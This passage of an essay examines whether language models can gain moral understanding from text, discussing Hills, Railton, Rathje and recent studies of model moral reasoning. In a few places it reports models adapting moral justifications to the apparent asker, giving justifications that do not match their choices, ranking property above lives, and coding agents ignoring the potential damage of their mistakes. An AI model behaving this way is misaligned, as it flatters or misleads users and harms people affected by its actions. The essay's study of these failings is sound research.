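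A model that finds the relevant features still has to connect them to a verdict. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports Haas and colleagues' warning that a model might imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments, which they call the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises another of their concerns, that moral competence depends on many interacting considerations, including non-moral and irrelevant ones.

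In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tried to test reasoning separately from values. They took arguments from encyclopedia articles about three moral theories, gave models either the premises or the conclusion along with a passage from the article, and asked them to supply the missing part. One argument's premises are that it can be rational to refuse a machine that guarantees a life of pleasure, and that refusing would be irrational if only pleasure and pain mattered. Its conclusion is that pleasure isn't the only thing of value in itself.

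Twelve models had average F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51, where 1 is perfect. These low scores were partly due to the instructions, which asked for every conclusion that the premises supported, although the researchers counted only one as correct. A model that listed the right conclusion and three others would find everything it was supposed to find, but only a quarter of its answers would count as correct. Its F1 score would be

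2 × (0.25 × 1) / (0.25 + 1) = 0.4

Kierans and colleagues then told newer models how many premises to supply:

| | Asked for all premises | Told how many |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The change raised scores by 0.14 to 0.18, more than the gap between the best and worst of the original twelve models. Another change of format, asking for only the single most likely conclusion, raised GPT-5.1's score to 0.667 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 0.200. Giving all five newer models the same improved instructions raised their average score from 0.51 to 0.58.

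It isn't clear how good these scores are, because the researchers had no human results for comparison. Another language model did the grading, and it agreed only moderately with a human grader. The grading model sometimes gave no credit when a model correctly split one claim into two.

Removing the passage from the article made little difference and often improved the scores. Kierans and colleagues think the models had already learned these arguments, which are famous. They acknowledge that reconstructing an argument doesn't show that a model can apply a moral theory to a new case. Testing that would require cases like Ethan's, where nobody has published the argument and the model must first notice the children.

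## Whether representing moral judgements amounts to ethical understanding

Philosophers distinguish knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why it is wrong. A model can predict that most people would condemn Ana's lie to her neighbour, and a child can learn the same verdict by asking a parent. Both might still be unable to say what was wrong with the lie, or to recognise the same wrong in a case that looks different.

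### What understanding requires

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, starts from a puzzle about taking other people's word on moral questions. If you wonder whether it is acceptable to eat meat, you can reasonably take a friend's word on whether animals suffer. It seems odd to take her word that eating them is wrong without considering her reasons, even though you would gain knowledge if she were right. Hills argues that this is because you would know it was wrong without understanding why.

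Let *p* be a moral claim, such as "Ana's lie was wrong", and let *q* be the reason it is true, such as "she deceived her neighbour for her own gain". On Hills's account, you understand why *p* if you judge that *p*, judge that *q* is the reason, and have six abilities. In the table, *p*′ and *q*′ are a similar claim and reason, for instance about a man who hides the faults of a car he is selling.

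| Ability | Could a model learn it from text? |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why *p* | Probably, since advice columns and court judgments are full of such explanations |
| Explain why *p* in your own words | Probably, though the explanation may have nothing to do with how the model reached its verdict |
| Conclude *p* from *q* | Yes, for familiar reasons |
| Conclude *p*′ from *q*′ | Partly, but remembered verdicts are less help |
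| Given *p*, supply *q* | Yes, for familiar cases, because people often state a verdict and its reason together |
| Given *p*′, supply *q*′ | Partly, but some models have done worse than people at finding what matters in new cases |

Hills compares these abilities to know-how, such as riding a bicycle, which people acquire through practice rather than by being told. This doesn't rule out learning them from text, because predicting the text of a huge number of moral discussions is a form of practice, although it is practice at continuing what people say rather than at deciding what to do.

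Other parts of the definition are harder for a model to satisfy. Nobody can understand why an act is wrong if it isn't wrong, so accurately predicting a mistaken verdict doesn't amount to understanding. The definition also requires a judgement, so a model with no attitudes of its own could have all six abilities and still lack understanding. An interpretationist would reply that using the six abilities reliably is excellent evidence that a model makes judgements.

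Hills discusses a case from the philosopher Karen Jones about Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it. He recognises blatant examples and can sometimes follow an explanation of a subtle one, but he can't then recognise the next subtle case himself. A model that does well on published moral cases and badly on unfamiliar ones has much the same problem. Jones thinks Peter should trust the women who tell him that a man is sexist, and Hills agrees that relying on testimony is sometimes the best a person can do.

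In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Paulina Sliwa rejects Hills's account. She argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that a list of abilities to explain and infer leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. On her view, a model that judges well but explains badly would more easily qualify as having moral understanding. It would be harder for a model to qualify if understanding what is wrong with a lie partly depends on having been deceived, because text contains only other people's accounts of being deceived.

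### Explaining, noticing and weighing

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors set out a plan for testing the moral competence of language models. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, told UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, that a competent model must give appropriate answers because of the morally relevant considerations. For example, a model's verdict on a husband who lied to his wife should depend on whether he was hiding a surprise party, but not on whether he lied on a Monday or a Tuesday. Researchers can change one such detail at a time and check whether the verdict changes when it should. May doesn't think current models are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

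A good explanation of a moral choice is weak evidence of moral competence. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared the explanations and choices of 13 models using a scale of moral development, on which appeals to general principles count as more advanced than appeals to self-interest. Some models gave advanced justifications for much less advanced choices. The paper's proposed explanation is "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have learned how mature moral reasoning sounds. People also invent respectable reasons for what they have already decided, so the mismatch would be stronger evidence against the models' competence if it were larger in models than in people.

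Noticing that a moral question has come up is a separate problem. In *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot three questions that explicitly mentioned dignity. In one, a policeman in nineteenth-century South Africa orders an Indian man off the pavement. All three models answered these questions well. But in four scenarios where the values at stake were only implicit, ChatGPT failed every time, Copilot succeeded once, and Gemini had mixed results in two and failed the others. The test was small and the models are now old. In *Is moral understanding a kind of moral vision?*, Hills (2024) suggests that moral understanding may be a kind of perception, in which case failing to notice what is at stake would be a failure of understanding.

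A model that understands moral reasons should also be able to weigh them against one another. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests a minimum condition for this, which is that the model's comparisons don't form a circle. Suppose a model judges that upsetting civilians is worse than betraying an ally, that betraying an ally is worse than destroying a shrine, and that destroying a shrine is worse than upsetting civilians. It can't have reached these verdicts by ranking the acts from bad to worse, however good its explanations are.

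The researchers gave five models pairs of short descriptions, each describing a violation of one of seven moral principles, and asked which violation was worse. They used six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which produced 12 sets of answers per model and 60 in total. The model's majority choices fitted a single ranking in 36 sets, but only eight sets followed a ranking at least 90% of the time for every pair.

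Even 36 is far more than chance would produce. Seven principles make 21 pairs, so there are 2²¹ patterns of answers, and only 7! = 5,040 of them fit a ranking. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a ranking about once in 400 sets. But the rankings were unstable. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, reversing the order of the descriptions changed the ranking or the points where the answers failed to fit one. At one severity level, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

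When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm first and disloyalty last, as for most people. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. A model's average can agree with human opinion even if the model never applies that ranking to actual cases. The researchers turned the models' reasoning off, so the results apply to immediate answers. They also note that the order of presentation can reverse people's moral choices too.

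### Learning the concept of morality from discourse

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, argue that base models already grasp morality before any post-training. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. A concept consists of connections. The concept of fairness, for example, is everything that "fairness" signifies and everything that signifies fairness.
2. Values are "social objects", which exist through the ways people use them and argue about them. A child learns what fairness is from how others talk and behave, and contributes to it by shouting "That's unfair!"
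3. People work out what their values mean largely in language, so the whole body of text is a good record of them.
4. A model trained on enough of that text reproduces the connections, and so has the concept.

On this view, a model has already learned many moral outlooks before developers train it to be ethical, and the developers remove most of them and keep the ones they prefer.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) provides some evidence for the fourth step. It describes probes trained to detect six moral categories, such as care and loyalty. The directions they found overlapped but did not merge into a single general moral direction. The direction for a dilemma partly combined the directions for the two conflicting values. The arrangement seemed to reflect the statistics of the training text, as Pock, Ye and Moore would expect.

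The argument is convincing if grasping morality means knowing what people consider unfair and what they associate with unfairness. But an anthropologist can know in detail what a society considers honourable without believing that anyone should fight a duel. Pock and colleagues accept that the society models learn from is unjust, and that text leaves out cultures with mainly oral traditions. They also suggest that if a model approved of helping a friend spread fake news, we might treat its answer as evidence of a moral outlook found in society instead of correcting the answer. That is a reasonable way to study a society, but it doesn't allow for the possibility that the model or the society is wrong.

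Their best reply is that text records people's ideals, which are often better than their behaviour. People also use the concept of fairness to criticise their own society, and a model that has learned the whole concept has learned how people make such criticisms. This doesn't show that the model would make them itself. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of "moral mimicry", in which models adapt their moral justifications to whoever appears to be asking.

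### Learning to respond to what matters

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, focuses more on a skill, ethical sensitivity, than on concepts. He describes it as a reliable capacity to detect the ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. He argues that children acquire it much as they learn about causes and other minds. They form expectations, notice when these fail, and build better models of the people around them. A child who can tell an accident from a deliberate act can predict what will happen next and judge whether someone meant harm.

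Adults do little of this teaching directly. In a range of cultures, three- and four-year-olds resist an authority's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, and they give that as their reason.

Railton also polled his students about runaway trolleys that will kill five workers unless somebody intervenes:

| Intervention | Students in favour |
|---|---|
| Switch the trolley to a track where it will kill one worker | about 80% |
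| Push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley | about 25% |
| Beckon to a large man so that he steps onto the track and stops it | 30–40% |
| Wave the five workers off the track, which also leads another man onto it | 70–90% |

Some psychologists explain the reluctance to push the man as an emotional reaction to using physical force, but beckoning involves no force. Railton then asked the students how they would feel about a roommate who had intervened. Most said they would trust a roommate less for pushing or beckoning, but not for switching or waving. He infers that the students were partly judging what kind of person would do such a thing. He acknowledges that the polls were informal.

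If moral judgement relies on modelling what people want and how they tend to behave, predicting text should help a language model learn it, because people's wants and tendencies also affect what they write. Railton noted that language systems had begun to learn grammar from prediction alone, and asked whether similar methods could extract ethically relevant features from human interaction. However, children find out how others react to their own behaviour when they share toys or get into fights, while a model in pretraining gets only reports of what other people did. Railton's proposals for machines also involve working alongside people, which is closer to how developers now train agents than to pretraining on text.

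### When common opinion is wrong

David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that statements about what *is* don't by themselves establish what *ought* to be. "Most people condemn lying" doesn't entail "lying is wrong" unless we add that whatever most people condemn is wrong. Kilov and colleagues make a similar point with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, so we wouldn't call it good at mathematics.

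Railton agrees that ethics can't be a matter of sampling opinion. In the interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (Future of Life Institute, 2020), he points out that the average moral view was very different two or three hundred years ago, and that we think it has improved in some ways. But he thinks moral learning is still possible. Nobody can prove from nothing that they know anything about the physical world either, so people rely on methods of criticism, such as checking evidence, that have worked well so far. Ethics has such methods too, including treating similar cases alike and giving everyone's interests equal weight. A model can learn them from text, because people write down their arguments as well as their conclusions.

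A learner that only counts opinions will still inherit shared errors, and more text can make this worse. Suppose a common prejudice leaves each writer with only a 40% chance of being right about some moral question. If the writers judge independently, the majority view among 25 writers will be right about 15% of the time, and among 101 writers only about 2% of the time. Pooling helped in the example of the barely visible coin because each writer was more likely to be right than wrong.

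The best reply is that the text also contains the minority's arguments. A reader of the debates over slavery can notice that its defenders claimed rights for themselves that they denied to the people they enslaved. But next-token prediction doesn't train a model to favour the abolitionists. To predict both sides well, the model has to learn how each side argues. Something else, such as post-training, would have to make it favour the better argument.

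People also learn much of their morality from others. Erich Matthew Jones argues that philosophers should take seriously the idea that testimony is the only basic source of justification for moral beliefs. If that is right, learning ethics from what people wrote would not by itself put a model at a disadvantage.

### Knowing without caring

Immanuel Kant compared two shopkeepers who give their customers the correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and held that only the first one's action has moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right. A model that is honest only because human raters preferred honest answers also seems not to be responding to the reasons that make honesty right.

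A model might also know all about people's moral opinions and be indifferent to them. Robert Howell argues that people who rely on moral testimony may lack the feelings and motives that normally go with a moral belief, and so lack virtue. Hills replies that this can happen however a belief is formed, since a person might "just see" that helping the needy is right and not care very much. Her six abilities don't include caring, so on her account indifference counts against a model's virtue more clearly than against its understanding.

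Railton doesn't think ethical sensitivity requires feelings. Governments, companies and universities have none, yet they can make commitments, keep to rules and take others' interests into account. In his example, a system could translate a line of French poetry as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" rather than "Where are the snows of previous years?" without feeling nostalgia. But he requires a system to give weight to other people's goals when it decides what to do, which is a kind of concern even without feeling.

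Predicting text doesn't require this kind of concern, because a model has to predict cruel characters as well as kind ones. The objection therefore applies more strongly to base models than to assistants, whose post-training rewards helpfulness. It still applies to assistants to some extent, because the coding agents that worked from incomplete instructions took little account of how much damage a mistake could do.

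Railton also suggests that ethical sensitivity and general intelligence may be hard to separate. He cites evidence that psychopaths tend to have trouble with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. This is weak evidence about machines, because in people the ethical and cognitive problems might come from the same differences in the brain.

### Rathje's ethical compass

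Rathje compares a model's training with a child's upbringing. Models and children both absorb a culture's norms and get feedback on their behaviour. But adults also explain to children why they should act in certain ways, and many people develop an "ethical compass" that lets them reject what their culture taught them. Rathje thinks models get the norms and the feedback without explicitly getting the reasons, so they may preserve a society's bad traditions along with its good ones.

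Altepeter's *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills's contrast between a virtuous person, who is "her own moral compass", and someone who merely has access to one. A model trained on the writings of Kantians, utilitarians and others has access to many sources of moral guidance that conflict with one another.

Rathje's claim about reasons needs qualifying, because text is full of reasons. "Don't lie to him, he'll have nothing for breakfast" contains a reason as well as an instruction. But nothing in pretraining distinguishes a good reason from an equally common bad one. In Constitutional AI, a later stage of training that Pock and colleagues prefer to training on human ratings, a model uses a written list of principles to criticise and improve its own answers. But the developers choose the list, so a model that follows it has not shown that it could reject a bad list.

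Rathje accepts that a moral compass might emerge without anyone designing it. Humans are also physical things shaped by their surroundings, and some still break with their culture. So the fact that a model's values come from its training doesn't show that it could never do the same.

A badly trained model would also disagree with the majority, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a model has a moral compass. Researchers could train a small model on text from an invented society that condemns stealing food from hungry people unless they are left-handed. The text would explain that stealing is wrong because the victim suffers, and mention that left-handed people suffer just as much. A model that had learned only the society's opinions would keep the exception, whereas one that rejected it and gave the suffering as its reason would be using the society's own principle against one of its customs.

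### A person or a resource

Kant held that everything has either a price or a dignity. People have dignity, so they cannot be exchanged for something of equal value, as things with a price can. Utilitarians want to maximise overall benefit, so they are willing to compare what happens to some people with what happens to others. Rathje points out that fair distribution also requires comparisons, for instance to identify which groups have too few jobs or too little money.

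He hypothesizes that training a model to distribute things fairly may also encourage it to compare the value of people's lives. He thinks this could depend on the prompt. If a prompt introduces someone as a plumber, the model's attention mechanism may connect that person with pipes and repairs, and the model may weigh the plumber's value against other resources. If the prompt instead emphasizes that the plumber is a human being, the model may refuse to make the comparison. As training improved both the model's fairness and its respect for persons, the two could conflict more often.

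There are two difficulties with this. First, comparing people's claims to a resource is different from comparing their worth, and giving more to those who have less can be a way of respecting everyone equally. A hospital with one kidney and two patients can choose between them by drawing lots, without ranking them. Second, ordinary opinion doesn't divide neatly into Kantian and utilitarian camps. Rathje writes that a Kantian would never divert the trolley, yet most of Railton's students would divert it and would not push the man. A model that gave both answers might just be predicting people well, without confusing a person with a thing.

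Rathje offers no experiment, though he recommends having people write cases that probe boundaries such as the one between human and non-human. A direct test would give a model the same facts about two patients after an introduction about either the workforce or individual people. The model could choose a patient, draw lots or decline to rank them. Let *R* be the percentage of answers that rank the patients by their usefulness. The effect of the introduction is then

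*F* = *R*(workforce) − *R*(individuals)

Researchers would measure *F* before and after training the model on fair distribution. These invented figures show what different results would mean:

| | *R*, workforce | *R*, individuals | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12% | 10% | 2 points |
| After training, if Rathje is right | 25% | 11% | 14 points |
| After training, if the model has become more utilitarian in general | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

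Training a second copy of the model for just as long on something unrelated would show whether fairness training in particular was responsible. The researchers would also need to swap the order of the patients, given how much order affected Wasson and colleagues' models. Questions about dividing money would show whether the model had simply stopped making comparisons of any kind.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a later study, bears on part of the hypothesis. Models chose between patients and often disagreed with most people about controversial cases. One consideration, such as how many serious crimes a patient had committed, frequently decided the choice regardless of others, such as having children to support. This shows that models rank patients, sometimes more rigidly than people do, but it doesn't show that the ranking depends on whether a prompt presents the patients as people or as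 resources.

*A Comparative Analysis of Ethical and Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025) reports results closer to what Rathje feared. When dilemmas included a brilliant scientist or a USB stick with critical data, some models justified putting property or the benefit to humanity ahead of lives. However, adding a scientist changes the facts as well as the framing, and the instructions required a definite answer. Neither study measured the effect of fairness training, so Rathje's main prediction remains untested.

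### Moral facts and material facts

Text about a shop usually reaches a model through somebody's beliefs about the shop. Whether text about right and wrong is any closer to its subject depends on what makes an act wrong:

| What makes an act wrong | How text relates to it | Advantage over learning physics from text |
|---|---|---|
| People's actual attitudes | Text expresses those attitudes | Large |
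| The attitudes people would have if they were informed and impartial | Text expresses their actual attitudes and their arguments for changing them | Some |
| Something that doesn't depend on attitudes | Text expresses people's beliefs about it | None |

If people's actual attitudes determine what is wrong, a model that predicts those attitudes accurately can identify what is wrong, although someone must still decide whose attitudes count. But this view has the unwelcome consequence that, in a society where nearly everyone approved of slavery, the few who condemned it were mistaken. If what is wrong depends instead on the attitudes people would have if they were informed and impartial, those few could have been right, but a model would have to infer what people would think after hearing the arguments. Text contains the arguments but seldom records what everyone would conclude from them.

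If wrongness doesn't depend on attitudes, ethics may be harder than physics to learn from text. A false belief about a bridge's strength can lead to its collapse, which people then write about. No instrument measures wrongness. Railton, a moral realist, thinks moral ideas do face a practical test, because groups whose members trust and help one another solve more of their problems. But this test can take a very long time to expose an injustice, since the people who suffer from it often lack the power to end it and may have had little chance to write about it.
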